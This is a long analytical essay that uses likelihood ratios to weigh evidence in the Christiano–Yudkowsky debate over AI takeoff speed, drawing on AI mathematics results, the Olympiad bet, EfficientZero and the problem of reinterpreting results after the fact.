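In 2021 Christiano gave Yudkowsky an example of how a set of bets could work. Suppose there are eight events, and Christiano gives each a 4% chance while Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If the events are independent and none happens, the ratio in Christiano's favor is

$$\left(\frac{0.96}{0.88}\right)^8 \approx 2.0$$

If exactly one happens, the ratio in Yudkowsky's favor is

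$$\frac{0.12}{0.04} \times \left(\frac{0.88}{0.96}\right)^7 \approx 1.6$$

| Events that happen | Ratio | Chance if 4% is right | Chance if 12% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 for Christiano | 72% | 36% |
| One | 1.6 for Yudkowsky | 24% | 39% |
| Two or more | 5.3 or higher for Yudkowsky | 4% | 25% |

Eight bets are not many. If Yudkowsky's figure is right, there is still a 36% chance that the results favor Christiano.

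The average evidence from one question gives a rough idea of how many are needed. If $p$ is the correct probability and $q$ is the rival forecast, each question yields on average

$$D = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

bits in favor of the correct forecaster. For the Olympiad forecasts of 16% and 8%, this is 0.0498 bits if 16% is right and 0.0407 bits if 8% is right. Odds of 10 to 1 require $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Dividing gives about 67 independent questions in the first case and 82 in the second.

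| The two forecasts | Questions needed if the higher is right | Questions needed if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | 67 | 82 |
| 4% and 12% | 42 | 58 |
| 33% and 67% | 10 | 10 |
| 25% and 75% | 4 | 4 |

These figures are averages, and luck can change the result considerably. Even after 67 questions on which 16% is the right probability, there is about a 14% chance that the combined evidence favors the forecaster who said 8%.

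Four questions to which the rival views assign probabilities of 25% and 75% would shift belief as much as 67 questions to which they assign 8% and 16%. However, Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to find even one question with the wider gap. He pointed out that few events within five years are 75% likely without being obvious to everybody.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI has solved many famous mathematics problems since the medal, and these might seem to supply the missing questions. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane that had been open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, similar news has come almost daily since. In July two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad,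 AFP reported.

A solution to Navier–Stokes, a problem about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, came in September. It covers fluids with a smooth outside force acting on them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credited the solution to both people and AI, and put OpenAI's computing bill at $15 million or more.

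On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another result concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that these zeros all have real part 1/2, and the new proof showed that none has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis itself (djbinder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

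If an observer treated the October results as 372 independent questions, small differences in how likely each one was under the two views could produce almost any combined ratio. If each were only 5% more likely on the fast view, the combined ratio would be $1.05^{372}$, or about 76 million to 1. But the results aren't independent, because they all came from one unreleased model. OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Once an observer knows that this model can prove hard theorems in one area, its success in another is much less surprising.

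Some of the results also depend on one another logically. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, and four papers in the release cite the one about the zeta function.

The connection extends beyond mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the Olympiad silver and gold medals, AI's part in new proofs, and its discovery of software flaws, and noted that they all "stem from a common underlying technology". Clark was arguing that this technology keeps improving, but because his examples share it, they are not independent evidence about takeoff.

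### Why a second result adds little

An invented example shows how quickly additional milestones stop adding much evidence. Suppose that training language models to reason either works very well for mathematics or does not. People who expect fast takeoff give "works very well" a 40% chance, and people who expect slow takeoff give it 20%. The possible results are, in order, Olympiad gold, a perfect score, and a wave of solved problems. Each has a 90% chance of happening if the training works very well and a 10% chance if it does not.

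Gold has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% on the fast view and 26% on the slow view, a ratio of 1.6. After gold, both camps are much more confident that the method works. The probability of a perfect score is then 79% on the fast view and 65% on the slow view, a ratio of only 1.2.

| Results so far | Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | Correct ratio | Ratio if treated as independent |
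|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 42% | 26% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gold and a perfect score | 33% | 17% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Gold, a perfect score and the wave | 29% | 15% | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The correct ratio can never exceed 2, however many results follow, because the results are evidence that the method works, and that was only twice as likely under the fast view as under the slow view.

In 2021 Christiano guessed, "without almost any thinking about it", that in five years automated provers would be able to solve about 10% of the problems on the Olympiad shortlist, excluding geometry and one type of inequality. Perfect scores in July 2026 make that guess look far too low. But anyone who has already counted AI's Olympiad gold medal against him should shift their beliefs very little further for this second miss, because both misses came from the same underestimate of AI mathematics.

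An expert's change of mind can also easily lead observers to count the same evidence twice. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November 2026, Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies do not slow down. Superintelligence that soon would rule out a slow takeoff as he defines it, so his estimate is a large concession for someone who leans towards that view. It may reflect evidence that outsiders lack, since he recently joined OpenAI's board. But he has also seen the same published results as everyone else, and an observer who has already updated on those should not update on them again because Christiano did.

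A later milestone can still be strong evidence if the two views disagree about how likely it is after the first. Suppose that, once AI has won the gold medal, the fast view gives a 30% chance that AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis within 16 months, and the slow view gives 10%. A proof in that time would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the fast view, even if it came from the same technology as the medal. The speed of progress between milestones is therefore better evidence about takeoff than the number of milestones passed.

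### Was the wave a break in trend?

djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. The increase is not confined to one easy kind of problem. Counterexamples, which can sometimes come from a lucky search, make up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release.

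The number of solved problems can jump sharply even when AI's ability rises steadily. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and AI's ability starts three standard deviations below the average problem and rises by one standard deviation every six months. It would have solved about 5 problems at the start, 91 after six months, 635 after a year and 2,000 after eighteen months.

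The results from before the wave fit this picture fairly well. In spring 2025 a team tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that AI next solved obscure problems that perhaps nobody had seriously attempted. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, a partial result came six weeks before the full one. Many mathematicians were still astonished. One of them, Tim Santens, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought the October result on the zeta function "complete science fiction".

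In 2021, Yudkowsky compared this kind of defense to a shell game in which AI's visible abilities jump, someone points to an underlying measure that stayed smooth, and everyone then expects the visible effects of AGI to be gradual. Christiano answered that he was happy to make predictions about visible things too, such as how much people pay for AI or how it scores on existing tests. So proponents of the slow view can't explain away every jump, but they only have to explain jumps in quantities they expected to change smoothly.

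Christiano's prediction of smooth progress probably did not cover the number of open problems solved. In the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra used early aircraft to explain which quantities it does cover. It applies to something like the cost per mile of travel, which many people work hard to reduce, but not to the height of a flight, which hardly anyone was trying to improve. Solving famous conjectures earned AI companies little directly, and progress in a field like that can jump when a company decides to spend $15 million on a single problem.

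The time AI takes to go from matching people to far exceeding them would be a better test, and in mathematics it was short. But Yudkowsky worried that both sides would claim to have predicted the same trend in this measure.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed one of the problems that AI has now solved, the Riemann hypothesis. World output is growing at less than half of 7% a year, so the proof meets the condition in Christiano's forecast, which he gave a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky gave it 40% to 65%, so the proof favors his view by a factor of 1.2 to 2.

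Both numbers should be discounted somewhat. Alpöge worked with the models, and the 2021 discussion did not settle whether a joint effort would count as a machine proof. The proof also came after the medal, which should already have raised both men's expectations. If the medal would have moved Christiano to 50% and Yudkowsky to 60%, the proof would add only a factor of 1.2.

Aaronson writes that in 2006 even skeptical computer scientists would have agreed that a machine takeover could not come without warning, and that one warning would be AI solving Millennium Prize Problems. That expectation had no date or probability, and it is not clear which view of takeoff it supports. Aaronson emphasizes that the warnings have arrived, but people who expect a slow takeoff also expected clear warnings.

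Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, would measure takeoff by AI's effect on physical technology. The wave has so far had little such effect, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the October results. Patel argues that the effect will come through AI research, which he says resembles the checkable problems that AI now solves well, because a company can find out whether a new training method works without a deep theory of why. That argument persuaded him to expect superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He may be right, but his argument makes the mathematics evidence about takeoff only for people who accept that AI research resembles those problems.

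### Results that point in opposite directions

The medal favors fast takeoff and AI revenue favors slow takeoff. The result of multiplying their ratios depends on the estimates chosen for each. The medal's ratio is 2 if views on takeoff explain the whole gap between the two forecasts, and about 1.2 if they explain a quarter of it. The revenue ratio is 3 on Christiano's original scale, 1.5 on the averaged reading, and 1 if the fast view implies nothing about revenue at this level.

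| | Revenue ratio 3 | Revenue ratio 1.5 | Revenue ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medal ratio 2** | 1.5 for slow | 1.3 for fast | 2 for fast |
| **Medal ratio 1.2** | 2.5 for slow | 1.25 for slow | 1.2 for fast |

The middle cell of the bottom row seems the fairest choice, and it would move an observer from even odds to about 56% for slow takeoff. But other cells in the table would move them the other way, so the net figure depends mostly on how someone reads the two views.

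Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the medal and the revenue are independent under each view, which is doubtful because the same language models produced both. Suppose that under the fast view, revenue originally had a one in three chance of reaching $100 billion before takeoff. Someone who holds that view and learns that language models have won Olympiad gold, with no takeoff yet, should expect those models to earn more. If the chance rises to one half, the revenue ratio falls from 3 to 2, which cancels a medal ratio of 2 in the opposite direction.

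When two results cancel like this, a third view may explain both better. Take someone who expects powerful AI soon but a slow takeoff. This person might give gold 16%, as Yudkowsky did, and regard $100 billion of revenue as certain, as Christiano's argument does. Treating the two results as independent for simplicity, the three views give the pair these probabilities:

- early and slow: 0.16 × 1 = 16%
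- Christiano's forecast for gold with slow takeoff: 0.08 × 1 = 8%
- Yudkowsky's forecast for gold with fast takeoff: 0.16 × 1/3 = 5.3%

An observer who started with equal belief in all three views would end with 55% on the first, 27% on the second and 18% on the third. Comparing only Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views would have hidden the shift toward the first, since the ratio between those two is just 1.5.

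### Choosing which results to count

All of these calculations take the list of milestones as given. In practice, someone chose it, often after seeing what happened.

Suppose there are 20 independent milestones, each 10% likely on the slow view and 20% likely on the fast view. Two of them happen, which is the expected number on the slow view. A supporter of fast takeoff who mentions only those two can report a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 = 4 in favor of fast takeoff. The 18 that do not happen favor slow takeoff by a ratio of $(0.9/0.8)^{18}$, or about 8.3, so all 20 together favor slow takeoff by 8.3/4, or about 2.1.

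Someone who hears only about a success can partly correct for this by asking how likely it was that at least one milestone would happen. For the 20 milestones, that probability is 88% on the slow view and 99% on the fast view. If the supporter would have mentioned whichever one happened, hearing about it should shift the odds toward the fast view by a factor of only 1.1.

AI mathematics has the same problem on a larger scale. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". To address this, they fixed a list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models then attempted every problem with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6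 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems for the October release, so the 372 results are about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues put the share of full solutions among the 372 at 63%, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. The rates of 3%, 6% and 45% differ mainly because the problems, models and budgets differed, and a reader who saw only lists of solved problems could not tell the rates apart.

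The rules for counting a success can change as well. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved research problems, used to credit AI only with results it reached entirely by itself, and counted joint efforts as human solutions. Epoch AI changed the policy on 16 September 2026, after people actively directing AI had solved several problems. Under the old policy, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably have counted as a human solution.

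The medal and revenue were not a random sample of milestones either. Christiano proposed revenue as a test when it was already approaching $1 billion and growing quickly. The Olympiad bet is famous partly because Yudkowsky won it. Far fewer people mention his very tentative guess that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized, even though companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities.

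Yudkowsky and Christiano chose one pair of signs beforehand. In 2021 Yudkowsky summarized them as huge increases in GDP for Christiano's view and quick success at the Olympiad for his own, and called this a "pretty bare portfolio". Only the Olympiad result has arrived, but this favors Yudkowsky's view less than it might seem, because only the Olympiad question had a deadline, which was in 2025.

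## How results are reinterpreted afterwards

Unlike the Olympiad medal, most results in the takeoff debate did not settle a question that both sides had agreed on beforehand. People decided what those results meant after learning them, so they could also change their account of what a view had predicted or what a result shows, which is called post hoc reinterpretation.

People commonly reinterpret a result in four ways. They say it did not surprise them, find a graph on which it continues a smooth trend, change what "fast" or "slow" takeoff means, or argue about what an old statement meant. Any of these can be honest, since some people really were not surprised and readers do misread old statements. But an honest correction and an excuse are often worded the same way, so telling them apart takes some work.

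### A refutation that shrank

In November 2021, while Christiano and Yudkowsky were still looking for something to bet on, a research team published EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames (about two hours of play). DeepMind's earlier system MuZero had used 200 million. In a published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI".

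The two frame counts differ by a factor of 2,000, but MuZero had also reached higher scores, and Yudkowsky said he could not tell how many frames it would have needed to match EfficientZero. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the paper reported scores 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought a ratio of scores meant little and wanted to know how much more experience the older system would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that this was the right measure. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for arguing early that larger models would keep improving, estimated that the older system would need about four times as much.

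Yudkowsky anticipated that Christiano might explain a large jump by saying that hardly anyone had worked on the benchmark for two years. He argued that hardly anyone might be working on the method that eventually leads to AGI either, so a jump could happen there too.

Christiano replied the next day that gains of about fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years would not be startling. A small academic group held the record for learning from so little play, which MuZero had never held, and EfficientZero mostly combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of planning moves. He would have been surprised if DeepMind had made a comparable effort in 2020 and failed, because he would then have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

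Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, suggested that if DeepMind had neglected this problem, that would itself count against the idea that companies working towards AGI make progress smooth, because DeepMind considered both Atari and learning from less data to be steps towards AGI. Christiano thought there was perhaps an even chance that DeepMind found this version of the problem uninteresting.

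Some of this could be checked. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, asked a friend at DeepMind about it. The friend said the company had tried the main trick before it was concerned with learning from little data, saw no benefit, and ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published a similar method within days, so outsiders were not far ahead of it.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn his claim as soon as he saw the estimate of a fourfold gain. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He had first thought the gain was 10 to 100 times, and he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was "standard software improvement speed" and did not challenge Christiano's view at all. Three weeks later Christiano argued that the episode had gone as he expected, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed, telling him "you win a Bayes point."

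Neither man had given a probability beforehand, so the size of that point is a guess. If a big jump had a 10% chance on Christiano's view and a 20% chance on Yudkowsky's, a jump would have favored Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. Its absence favors Christiano by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, which is about a sixth of a bit. Yudkowsky likewise said that if progress is jerky, Christiano gains a little in most weeks and Yudkowsky gains more once every year or two. That is correct, but this scoring only works if somebody records the uneventful weeks. Hardly anyone does, which was Christiano's main complaint.

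Yudkowsky was right to give up his claim, since it depended on the size of the jump and the jump turned out to be small. He also identified his mistake, which was forgetting that exciting news tends to be exaggerated by the time it reaches anyone. But the estimate of four was still uncertain. Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author and learned that the team had not measured the figure because the runs would have cost too much.

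### "I was not surprised"

Earlier that autumn, Christiano had said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky expected, and that AlphaGo was "very unsurprising". Yudkowsky answered that saying this in retrospect isn't enough. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, because Amodei had clearly predicted them.

Opinion about GPT-3 changed a lot after its release in 2020. Gwern recalled that much of the first reaction was disappointment. In *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern mocked the view, common about two years later, that better results from larger models were "boringly obvious" and had never been in doubt. One early critic of the GPT-3 paper had written that it showed existing trends continuing, and that they "would have predicted" another of its findings too, which may be true but which readers can't check.

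People who say such things are often sincere. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known result was. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes. Afterwards the students tried to recall their estimates, and they tended to remember higher figures than they had given for events they believed had happened.

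Fischhoff found the same bias when people judged events they had never forecast. In an experiment published in 1975, participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. Fischhoff told other participants that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and each group thought the passage pointed towards the outcome it had been given.

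Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues reviewed 95 studies of hindsight bias in 2004 and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. That is a moderate bias, so people's memories of what they predicted still have some value. But participants in these studies usually had no reputation at stake, unlike people who have argued about takeoff for fifteen years.

The bias makes the worse forecast look better than it was. Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 20% chance, their rival gave it 40%, and it happened. The likelihood ratio is 2 in the rival's favor. If the first forecaster honestly misremembers their forecast as 35%, the ratio appears to be only 1.14, and most of the evidence for the rival's view is lost.

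Old forecasts by other people provide a partial check. Metaculus gave about a 30% chance that an AI would beat a top Go player in 2016, and the forecast rose to 90% after news came out that AlphaGo had beaten the professional Fan Hui. Even the 30% probably reflected hints from DeepMind's head that a breakthrough was coming. Anyone who says they found AlphaGo very unsurprising is claiming to have known better than these forecasters, which is possible but needs evidence.

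### Choosing the graph afterwards

The longest argument over GPT-3 was about which graph to look at. In late 2021 Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who wrote many questions for Metaculus, posted a chart of language models' perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only one or two years of ordinary progress. Barnett concluded that it was a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one.

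Gwern replied that perplexity had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact. People were impressed because the model could do things that smaller models could not, such as picking up a new task from a few examples, and no one could tell from the perplexity figures when such abilities would appear. Gwern wrote an imaginary interview with someone who forecasts from the perplexity curve. The interviewer asked at what perplexity a model could break into computers, which ability would come next, and how much money the next small improvement would bring in. The forecaster could only offer to extend the curve, and said that no one had written down predictions of GPT-3's abilities beforehand.

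Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that Gwern was making two separate points. The first was that trends do not continue by themselves. Each method's gains eventually level off, so a curve stays straight only if researchers find another method in time, and the fact that they did is new information. Alexander agreed, but thought this did not affect Christiano's claim that progress is gradual. The second point, that progress can be gradual in perplexity but sudden in the abilities people care about, is a problem for the gradual view.

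Barnett replied that he found it a little suspicious that the smooth quantity was always easy to measure and the jumpy one hard. He argued that the lack of predictions counted against the gradual view only if its supporters had called GPT-3's abilities unlikely, and he knew of nobody who had. He also cited a Google paper on chatbots, in which human ratings of the answers' sense and specificity rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. He admitted that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might not follow this pattern.

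Another commenter explained how arithmetic ability could appear suddenly without any break in the underlying trend. Performance on such a task may follow an S-shaped curve, rising smoothly but steeply over a narrow range of model sizes. Developers increase size in large steps. GPT-3, for example, had about ten times as many parameters as the largest language model before it. A single step can therefore take performance from the bottom of the curve to halfway up, with no models in between to observe.

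People who favor sudden progress can also choose a graph that supports their view. One participant suggested plotting revenue from selling text completion, which might be zero until GPT-3 and then positive. Barnett pointed out that every new product goes from no revenue to some. In a similar argument about AlphaGo, a commenter accepted that the program's rating may have risen continuously inside DeepMind during development. But everyone outside DeepMind saw a sudden jump, and the commenter complained that some choice of measure, group and period will always give a roughly straight line.

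An invented example shows how much the freedom to reinterpret results afterwards weakens the evidence. Suppose there are ten reasonable measures of progress, and each independently has a 90% chance of staying smooth on the slow view and a 70% chance on the fast view.

| What the observer learns | Slow view | Fast view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure named beforehand stayed smooth | 90% | 70% | 1.3 for slow |
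| A measure named beforehand jumped | 10% | 30% | 3 for fast |
| At least one of the ten stayed smooth | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 |
| At least one of the ten jumped | 65% | 97% | 1.5 for fast |

A smooth graph found afterwards should therefore not shift belief between the two views, and a jump found afterwards should shift it much less than a jump in a measure named beforehand. Barnett's chart counts for a little, because Penn Treebank was a well-known benchmark long before GPT-3. But the chart shows perplexity, and neither side had a tested way to infer the disputed abilities from perplexity.

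### What "fast" used to mean

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of a jump lasting weeks or hours. In an online thread in 2025, someone suggested that it would still be very quick if models went from barely reasoning to being beyond human comprehension within a couple of years. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, objected that this was not the old claim. He had understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost no ability to do intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. He also thought that many predictions made at the time by people around the institute only made sense if one assumed that stronger claim.

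Shlegeris was not alone in this reading. An earlier post by Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. But Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that his argument would still hold if the jump took two years. A participant in a 2026 thread also cited a Yudkowsky paper from that period, in which he took no firm position on speed and stressed being ready for the fastest plausible case.

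Christiano's side also changed the meaning of fast takeoff. Shah recalled being asked around 2018 why he doubted fast takeoff, and answering that Christiano's definition seemed totally different from the one in earlier writing. He found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything remotely comparable existed. People now tell him that nobody was predicting that scenario and that their model only failed to rule it out. He was unsure whether this was true, but said he would have made bad predictions if he had deferred to his understanding of what Yudkowsky's institute had written.

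The same events can now count as either kind of takeoff. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought takeoff had already begun, since AI was speeding up programming and mathematics without being fully general. Another replied that Christiano had expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. If takeoff had started in a world this ordinary, Christiano would call it fast. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a series of notes by a co-writer of *AI 2027*, lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among widely used concepts that Larsen considers bad, because they are unclear and people define them differently.

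A change of definition can be legitimate. Christiano's test replaced a vague word with growth rates that anyone can look up. He once said he had set the threshold to be faster than any historical precedent. When a commenter found two apparent precedents in estimates of world output around the agricultural revolution, Christiano said he had been wrong. He corrected his description but kept the threshold, so the meaning of earlier forecasts didn't change.

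Christiano has also changed his probability, according to a commenter in the 2026 thread who had spoken to him a few days earlier. The commenter reported that Christiano now thought slow takeoff, by his own definition, only 40% likely, but did not pass on his reasons. In 2021 Christiano had given fast takeoff about 30%. If slow and fast takeoff are the only possibilities, his odds have moved from 7:3 in favor of slow takeoff to 3:2 in favor of fast takeoff, a factor of 3.5. But in 2021 he also gave perhaps 10–20% to there being no explosive growth. If he gave that possibility 15% both then and now, slow takeoff fell from 55% to 40% and fast takeoff rose from 30% to 45%, a factor of about 2.1.

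So several years of evidence have moved him by a factor of about 2.3, which he once said an Olympiad gold medal alone might do. Shorter timelines could explain much of the change, since they leave less time for a four-year doubling of output. In an earlier exchange he gave a 15% chance of explosive growth by 2030, and the person he was talking to predicted that raising this to 50% would push him towards a faster takeoff. The change doesn't mean he has adopted Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario. In 2021 he gave that scenario only 10–20%, compared with 30% for fast takeoff as he defined it, and the 2026 report has no new figure for it.

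### What an old statement meant

The 2025 thread began with a much older argument by Yudkowsky. He had drawn a scale of intelligence on which a village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side, far above a chimpanzee. Many readers took this to mean that AI would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly. One reader reasoned that if GPT-2 was roughly at a chimpanzee's level and GPT-4 was above the village idiot's, an AI at Einstein's level should have followed GPT-4 within about a year.

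In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he had been wrong about this. Shlegeris called it the most obvious mistake Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made, and said they had never publicly reckoned with it. Another participant asked Shlegeris what evidence he had in mind, and read the old post as being about how much room there is above human intelligence, not how long AI would take to get from one human level to another. Shlegeris reread the post, agreed and apologised for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then replied that Shlegeris had nothing to take back, because his own admission had been about the time it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

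Both readings were partly right. Yudkowsky's published argument was about distance, as the participant said, but he admitted that he had also expected a quick crossing. He would have had a good defense in a bet on the post's wording, but he chose not to use it. His admission is better evidence of what he expected than anything in the text, because it went against his interest.

It is less clear whether the expectation was badly wrong. One commenter thought it was too early to say, since language models had gone from hardly reasoning to Olympiad gold in eight months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and djbinder reported that Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If GPT-4 stands for the village idiot and the proof for Einstein, AI took about three years and eight months to get from one to the other. That is far longer than weeks but short compared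 with the decades AI research took to reach the lower level. The comparison is shaky because AI is now superb at some tasks and poor at others, and one participant remarked that the axis labelled "intelligence" is the part of the picture that has aged worst.

People have also disagreed about who predicted better overall. A participant in the 2025 thread reread part of the 2021 discussion and thought Christiano looked slightly better. Christiano had expected more revenue and investment before AGI, and smoother progress in coding. But he had also lost the Olympiad bet and apparently been wrong about Nvidia. The comparison was difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

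In 2026 somebody wrote that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted AI's course "pretty precisely". The commenter who relayed Christiano's 40% objected that this was basically one man, whose lead over Yudkowsky was not huge. Shah replied that he and others had publicly agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time. The commenter then withdrew the remark about one man but still held that nobody had predicted AI's course precisely. The exchange made the record more accurate because Shah could point to what he had said before the results came in.

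### Telling revision from evasion

One test is to ask whether the opposite result would also have counted as support. It relies on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after a result, weighted by how likely each result is. If $S$ is slow takeoff and $e$ is the news that some measure of progress stayed smooth, then

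$$P(S) = P(S \mid e)\,P(e) + P(S \mid \text{not } e)\,P(\text{not } e)$$

Suppose an observer gives slow takeoff a 60% probability, thinks there is an 80% chance that the measure stays smooth, and would raise that 60% to 65% if it does. A jump must then lower the observer's belief to 40%, so that the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes stays at 60%. Someone who would move to 65% after a smooth result but explain away a jump and stay at 60% breaks this rule.

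Christiano passes this test fairly well on EfficientZero. He listed three facts that supported his view: the gain was small, DeepMind had a similar result, and DeepMind wasn't interested in the benchmark. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of the three had been true. He wrote this afterwards, but on the second day of the argument he had already said that a serious failed effort by DeepMind would count against him.

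Yudkowsky's position is harder to score. He has said that there may be smooth trend lines underneath even as the world ends. If smooth graphs are equally likely before a fast takeoff and a slow one, then so are jumps, and EfficientZero could not have supported his view however large its gain. He can count jumps as evidence for his view only if he also accepts smooth progress as weak evidence for Christiano's. He accepted this when he conceded the point.

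The other test comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He thought scientists were entitled to protect a central theory by changing the assumptions around it. He called such a change progressive if it led to new predictions that could fail and some of them succeeded, and degenerating if it only accommodated what people already knew. The prediction of Neptune was progressive in this sense.

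Christiano explained EfficientZero by saying that DeepMind had not cared much about this benchmark. That was a small prediction of this kind, and what Barnes heard from her friend supported it. His general claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields is a larger difficulty. One critic imagined a small group achieving a sudden breakthrough with some "Technology X". A defender could then say that AI as a whole was crowded but Technology X was not, and if that defence is allowed, no result could refute the claim.

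Christiano's answer to the critic made a prediction that could be proved wrong. He argued that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, and that where a lot of money is at stake, people notice it and invest well before it overtakes the old one. Observers should therefore see the new technology catching up before it takes the lead. If an obscure and barely funded method suddenly beat established AI at something companies pay a lot for, the prediction would fail, and redefining the field afterwards to save it would be an evasion.

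Yudkowsky also revised his account of how the end might start. By 2021 he thought, reasonably, that a large laboratory with huge computing power was a more likely source than a small project, because recent advances had come from heavy spending. But when Karnofsky pressed him on how big the decisive improvement would be, he described a paper that seems to offer a 20% gain and happens to make a new kind of continual learning work for the first time. Because a 20% gain is unremarkable, no graph would show anything unusual beforehand.

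By Lakatos's standard, a change that makes a view harder to test should also produce a new prediction. Yudkowsky did predict in the same period that a network the size of GPT-3 should be able to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, once somebody found the right way to train it. Language models have since become very good translators, but Yudkowsky had given no date, and Christiano had said at the time that the idea did not surprise him.

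## Grading a detailed scenario against a view without dates

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025, gives many dates, unlike Yudkowsky's forecast about translation. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also published in April 2025, gives very few dates. It argues that AI will change society at roughly the speed of earlier technologies.

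Checking the scenario's dates against events isn't enough to choose between the scenario and the view without dates, because dates alone don't give the probabilities needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### A date is not a probability

In the scenario, coding agents score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The best actual score by then was 74.5%. Missing by 10.5 points would be a serious failure for forecasters who expected to be within three points, but unremarkable for those who allowed for fifteen. The scenario includes no range around its 85%, so we can't tell how serious its miss was.

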